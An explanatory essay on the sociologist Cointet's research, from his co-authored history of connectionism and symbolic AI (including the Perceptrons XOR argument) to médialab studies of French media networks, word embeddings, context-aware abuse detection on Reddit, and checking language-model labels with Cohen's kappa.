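The timeline shows connectionism clearly ahead from the mid-1990s, but Cardon and colleagues describe those years as a time when nobody wanted to have lunch with LeCun. They also write that connectionism took the lead under the name "deep learning", even though they date that term to 2006.

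Hindsight may explain part of the mismatch. The curve begins in 1935, before researchers could have written papers on most of the search terms, so its dates are probably those of the cited works, not the papers citing them. A study that reviewers dismissed in 1997 and that people began to cite in 2017 would then count towards 1997. The choice of search terms may also contribute. "Artificial neural network" also matches papers by engineers who used one to forecast river levels, for example, and such work could have prospered while the leading machine-learning conferences were rejecting papers on neural networks.

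A third possibility seems the most important. Connectionism could have overtaken symbolic AI without doing well itself, because symbolic AI was already in decline. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. Neither list of terms includes support vector machines, the method that actually displaced neural networks in those years. Adding a third collection of papers, on support vector machines and other statistical methods and dated by the citing paper, would test all three explanations.

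The co-citation map has a similar problem. Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of support vector machines, appears among the connectionists whose work his method pushed aside. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers famous for attacking symbolic AI, appear on the symbolic side. This probably reflects how co-citation works rather than a mistake in the data. A paper that compares a support vector machine with a neural network cites the inventors of both, and a paper about Minsky's programs may well cite Dreyfus's objections to them. The map therefore shows who comes up in the same discussions, often because they disagree. It is good evidence that AI has had two separate conversations, but the paper's account of alliances and feuds rests on the interviews and the written histories.

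All three interviewees took part in the revival, and Hinton and LeCun, the best-known people quoted from recordings, led it. The defenders of convexity appear mainly as F. remembers them, as mathematicians obsessed with optimisation. No one from symbolic AI was interviewed to describe losing, or to argue that the expert systems had worked better than their reputation. With only three interviews, this may reflect whom the researchers could reach in France. But sociologists of science usually try to explain winners and losers in the same way, and most of the testimony here comes from the winners.

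### What the book "Perceptrons" did

The question of who tells the story also applies to *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked neural networks. Its best-known result is that a single threshold neuron can't compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Such a neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is greater than a threshold t. To compute XOR, it must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Since t isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is then also greater than t, and the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

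Two layers solve the problem easily. One neuron detects whether at least one input is active, another detects whether both are, and a third fires when the first is active and the second isn't. The proof therefore rules out very little, and historians disagree about why it seemed to matter so much.

Cardon and colleagues describe the book as an excommunication. They follow the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who argues that Minsky and Papert's strategy was to establish symbolic AI as the definition of the field. After Rosenblatt's early death in 1971, they write, researchers abandoned neural networks and the funding stopped, though the book's effects probably went beyond what Minsky and Papert intended. Papert himself made fun of the connectionists' version in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert). He retold it as the story of Snow White, in which he and Minsky show the world a pig's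 heart (the one-layer perceptron) as proof that the princess is dead.

Liu gives a technical explanation. In his summary of a January 2024 essay, he writes that connectionism died in the 1960s because nobody could scale the networks up, and that it came back in the 1980s because backpropagation made this possible. In another essay, he asks why researchers resisted backpropagation for twenty years. His reasons include their belief that neurons must either fire or not fire, and their fear that training would get stuck in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. The first was a real obstacle, because the output of an all-or-nothing neuron jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so small changes in the weights usually don't change the output and the algorithm has no gradient to follow. LeCun was still arguing against the second objection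 in 2007.

The timeline in the 2018 paper gives some support to Liu. It shows symbolic AI taking the lead in the 1960s, several years before *Perceptrons* came out, so the book can hardly have started the decline of neural networks. The two accounts can also be combined. Without a way to train several layers, the networks would have disappointed people whatever Minsky and Papert wrote, but the concentration of money and computers in three universities helps explain why so few people were looking for a training method.

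### From perception back to abstract problems

One of the paper's conclusions is now dated. Cardon and colleagues wrote that connectionist machines had moved AI away from solving abstract problems and towards perceiving features in huge masses of sensory signals. This was a fair description in 2018, when the great successes were in images and speech. But in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's neural model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the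 next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Symbolic AI began with theorem proving, in Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist of 1956. Symbolic provers later settled some open problems, including the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996. A neural network, guided by a mathematician, has now settled a far more famous one. The program that checks the proof is still entirely symbolic, and "theorem prover" is one of the search terms that Cardon and colleagues used to collect the symbolic papers. In their vocabulary, the calculator is a neural network but the horizon is again a solution that is either correct or not, and no row of their table has this combination.

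Cointet, Cardon and Mazières were dismissive of calls to combine the two approaches, and pictured the symbolists who made them as clinging to the edge of a cliff. One was the psychologist Gary Marcus, who complained that deep learning is poor at abstraction and can't predict anything with certainty. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the first complaint. The second was more accurate, because a machine that applies explicit rules was needed to make the network's argument certain.

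## Studying public debate and using language models at the médialab

Cointet also works with some of the methods whose history he wrote with Cardon and Mazières, including word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers based on the words around it. At the médialab, he set out to use word embedding to follow public controversies.

Sciences Po médialab's *The médialab* lists the digital public space and the spread of AI through society among the lab's four research themes. Sociologists there work with engineers, who build tools to collect and explore web data, and with designers, who find ways to present the results and involve the public, for example in exhibitions. Cointet's study of the French media used data from two of the lab's programs: Hyphe, which follows links between websites, and Gazouilloire, which collects tweets.

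In December 2019 Cointet began coordinating *The Geometry of Public Issues* (GOPI), a 42-month project with €320,760 from the French national research agency. He chose three disputes about health in France: pesticide exposure, reluctance to vaccinate, and the threats of AI in medicine. He planned to collect news articles, Facebook posts, forum conversations and tweets about each, and to measure how far the key people and concepts move as a dispute passes from one setting to another.

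To see how a word can "move", suppose that an embedding has only two numbers per word, one for how often it appears near "protection" and one for how often it appears near "danger". In newspapers, "vaccine" is (4, 1), while on a forum it is (1, 4). In both places "medicine" is (3, 1) and "poison" is (1, 3). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words. For "vaccine" and "medicine" in the newspapers, it is

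(4×3 + 1×1) / (√17 × √10) ≈ 1.00

and for "vaccine" and "poison" it is about 0.54. On the forum the two values change places, so "vaccine" has moved from medicine towards poison.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word. A program learns them from the texts, and the individual numbers have no readable meaning, so two programs trained on different texts may store the same information in a different order. If the forum's program merely swapped the two columns, "vaccine" would also go from (4, 1) to (1, 4), even though nobody used the word differently. But "medicine" and "poison" would swap too, which would reveal the mistake. Researchers align two embeddings by rotating one until words with a stable meaning line up with their counterparts in the other. Any remaining movement is evidence of a change in use, provided the words assumed to be stable really are.

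### Why the texts still need a reader

Cointet calls GOPI's approach "computational hermeneutics", after the term for the interpretation of texts, and wants it to model the arguments people make. A word embedding can't do this alone, because "vaccines are poison" and "it is false that vaccines are poison" both put "vaccines" close to "poison". Someone has to read the sentences to tell which side the writer is on.

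In his 2017 habilitation, Cointet compared methods of text analysis by asking which sociological theories lie behind them, how they represent the act of speaking, and what kind of understanding their calculations allow. He applied these criteria first to co-word analysis and Prospéro, a French program for sociologists, then to topic models and embeddings. The act of speaking matters because one text can contain several voices. If an article quotes a minister who denies that a pesticide is dangerous and a farmer who insists that it is, a simple co-word map links both to "danger" without showing that they disagree.

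Sociologists have a more basic reason to distrust the newer methods, because computer scientists developed them independently of any sociological theory. Cointet and Parasie acknowledge this in *Ce que le big data fait à l'analyse sociologique des textes* (2018). A topic model finds words that tend to occur together, but those words may not correspond to an ideology, a social group or anything else a sociologist studies.

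Cointet and the sociologist Sylvain Parasie, his co-author, reply with a survey of recent investigations. They conclude that the methods can help sociologists who know how the texts came to be written, bring in data from outside the texts and adapt the algorithms to sociological reasoning. This is a large concession, because it means that no algorithm is valid for sociology in general. Researchers have to justify their choice of algorithm for each corpus, largely by reading the documents and learning about the people who produced them.

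### The French media in 2018 and 2019

Knowing how journalists work is very important for interpreting links between news sites. In *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021), Cointet, Cardon and colleagues asked whether the French media were as polarised as the American media. In the United States, Yochai Benkler and his colleagues had described a feedback loop in which outlets with huge audiences, such as Fox News and Breitbart, passed on stories from far-right websites.

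Cointet and colleagues started from existing lists of French outlets, followed their links to find more, and kept those with at least one incoming and one outgoing link. They divided the resulting network of 421 outlets and 20,992 links with a stochastic block model, which groups outlets with similar patterns of incoming and outgoing links. Three conspiracy sites that all link to Le Monde but never to one another could therefore form a block. Ordinary community detection instead groups outlets that have many links among themselves.

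The model sorted the outlets into eleven blocks within four larger groups, which the researchers labelled mainstream media, opinion journalism, specialised media and a "counter-informational space" of far-right, conspiracy and alternative-health sites. Links mostly run towards the mainstream. The median outlet in the innermost mainstream block receives links from 207 others, while the median outlet in the "Revolutionary Right" block receives links from 35 and links to 215. Counter-informational sites received less than 10% of all links, less than 5% of the tweets that cited any of the outlets, and about 3% of clicks on Facebook. Nearly two thirds of those tweets cited mainstream media.

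To estimate the politics of people sharing news, Cointet and colleagues mapped 368,831 Twitter accounts that each followed at least three members of parliament, placing accounts that followed the same politicians close together. They used a survey of experts on party positions to identify which direction on the map runs from left to right, then divided the accounts into nine equal groups. The outermost groups on both sides tweeted the most news, but when the researchers weighted accounts by their number of followers, news sharing peaked in the centre instead. This weighting gives only a rough estimate of what people saw, since one journalist with 500,000 followers counts as much as 5,000 people with 100 followers each.

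Cointet and colleagues conclude that France did not have the American pattern. This is convincing for ordinary news, because the gap between the mainstream and the fringe is wide. Their data measure less well how much attention the fringe received. French fact-checkers often post a screenshot of a dubious article instead of linking to it, so a site can be the subject of many articles without gaining a link. The Facebook data also leave out web addresses with 100 likes or fewer.

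The French editions of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik are in the right-wing block of opinion journalism, so tweets that cite them don't count towards the 5%. Conspiracy Watch, which monitors conspiracy theories, is in the same block. The 5% is therefore the share of tweets that cite sites with a certain pattern of links, and the share that cite misleading news could be higher or lower.

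The study describes a media environment that has since changed. The European Union banned RT and Sputnik in 2022, and Twitter, now X, ended free data access for researchers the following year. Even at the time, the yellow vests protest movement did not fit the calm picture, because it organised and expressed itself mainly on Facebook. Later research in the same line also uses more than a single left–right scale. *Mapping the digital political landscape* (Vendeville, 2026) places French users on 16 scales, including attitudes to elites, immigration and the environment, and gives positions for 400 websites.

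### Self-descriptions in eight countries

In *Expressing One's Identity Online*, Santagiustina, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the topics that left-wing and right-wing users mention in the short biographies on their social media profiles. They also examined whether the differences are the same across eight European Union countries.

The method compares the topics in the biographies of the two political groups, within each country and between countries. High similarity would mean that left and right present themselves in much the same terms, for instance through their jobs and families.

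Users write biographies to present themselves to an audience, so the data are better suited to showing which identities people display than to measuring which ones they hold. A user who leaves out religion may still be devout, and people who write nothing about themselves are missing from the data.

### Detecting abuse from the whole conversation

When a forum comment is only two words long, most of its meaning comes from what others wrote before it. In *Graphically Speaking*, Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) tested whether a program detects abuse on the discussion site Reddit better when it also receives the surrounding conversation.

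One of their examples is the comment "No u", which turns an accusation back on the person who made it. Friends also use it as a joke, and the classifier that received only those two words got it wrong. The version that also received the chain of replies above the comment correctly labelled it as abusive. That chain included a homophobic insult three steps up, and the comments in between reacted to it.

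The dataset contained about 25,000 comments from 16 Reddit forums known for abuse. Two trained people had labelled each comment after reading the thread up to that point, and settled disagreements under an expert's supervision. They noted that context was crucial in about a third of the abusive cases.

Some threads have more than 400 comments, so Nouri and colleagues kept roughly what a user would see on screen when writing a reply. That includes the original post, its five highest-scoring replies, the best reply to each of those, and the full chain leading to the comment in question. BERT, a fairly small language model, turns each comment into 768 numbers. A second network then repeatedly mixes each comment's numbers with those of its neighbours and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Each round brings in information from one step further away, so after three rounds a comment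 carries information from up to three steps away.

They compared this "graph" model with three simpler ones, averaging ten runs of each:

| What the program receives | F1 score | Correct when context was crucial | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comment alone | 0.745 | 70.7% | 81.7% |
| The conversation as one long text | 0.742 | 70.8% | 82.3% |
| Comments encoded separately, then merged | 0.749 | 71.0% | 83.0% |
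| The conversation as a graph, three rounds | 0.762 | 74.1% | 84.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of abusive comments that a program flags with the share of flagged comments that are abusive. A program that flags 76 of 100 abusive comments and wrongly flags 24 others scores 0.76.

The graph model's overall lead is small but fairly reliable. Its advantage on comments that depend on context is less certain, because the margins of error overlap slightly. The scores with two, three, four and five rounds do not differ significantly, so the evidence that a program must look three steps back comes mainly from the "No u" example. The comparison with one long text is slightly imperfect because that version used a different language model.

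Context can make a comment look more or less abusive. Nouri and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who saw the context changed 5% of their labels, mostly towards "toxic", and another in which seeing it reduced the share of tweets labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. People's judgements also depend on their background. Twelve annotators, mostly speakers of British English, labelled the Reddit data, and annotators in earlier research had often mistaken features of African American English for abuse. Nouri and colleagues therefore want people to oversee such systems and users to have a right of appeal.

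They also argue that their program is far smaller than generative language models and answers in a fraction of a second. But they did not run a generative model on the same comments, so it is unclear how much accuracy a moderator would lose by using the faster program.

### Generative social sciences

Cointet discussed generative models more broadly in a keynote at a conference held at the ENS de Lyon on 14 and 15 November 2024 (IXXI, *A Conversation between AI and the Humanities*, 2024). In the abstract, *Towards generative social sciences*, he distinguishes between studying how society uses AI, using AI to extend what researchers can do, and using AI as a new instrument and source for studying social, political and cultural life.

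In his own research on AI in society, Cointet analysed press articles with Maxime Crépel and others to find out how journalists and the people they quote criticise AI. In *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*, Crépel reports two kinds of criticism that exist side by side and involve different technologies, people and timescales. Unlike the 2018 history, which set out what critics should examine, this study recorded what they were already discussing. *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA* (Crépel, 2023) describes a larger project that follows debates about AI from 2011 to 2021 in Germany, Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The sources consulted contain no paper or interview by Cointet on AI risk or regulation.

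AI can extend a researcher's abilities by labelling texts. The conference programme *Generative Methods* (2023) includes a talk by Johanna Einsiedler and Simon Ullrich on using ready-made language models to sort Twitter accounts into categories. A model can label hundreds of thousands of accounts, compared with the few hundred a sociologist might label by hand.

To check such labels, the researcher first writes down what each category means and draws a random sample of texts. Two people then code the sample separately, without seeing the model's answers. If they often disagree, the categories need revision before the researcher can judge the model. Once the two coders have resolved their disagreements, the researcher compares the model's labels with theirs, using texts that were not used to write the model's instructions.

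Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose the human coders find 20 abusive comments in a sample of 100. A model that calls everything harmless agrees with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For that useless model, chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. A model that flags 20 comments, 12 of them correctly, agrees with the coders on those 12 and on 72 harmless comments, or 84% in all. Chance agreement is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.5. For comparison, the people who labelled the Reddit data reached 0.583 on a related measure, with six categories.

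This second model also flags 20 comments, the same number the coders found, so it might be adequate for a study that needs only the overall amount of abuse. But if most of the eight false alarms came from one group of speakers, a comparison between groups would be wrong, so the researcher should check the errors separately for each group.

At the 2023 conference, Petter Törnberg gave a keynote on simulating social media platforms with language models. The models play the users, and the researcher can change how the platform ranks posts and watch what happens. Human coding is less useful here because posts by simulated users have no correct labels. The researcher has to compare the simulated users with real ones, preferably in a situation that could not have been described in the model's training data. If the simulated users quarrel less after the ranking changes, the cause may be the new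 ranking, or it may be that the company that built the model trained it to be polite.
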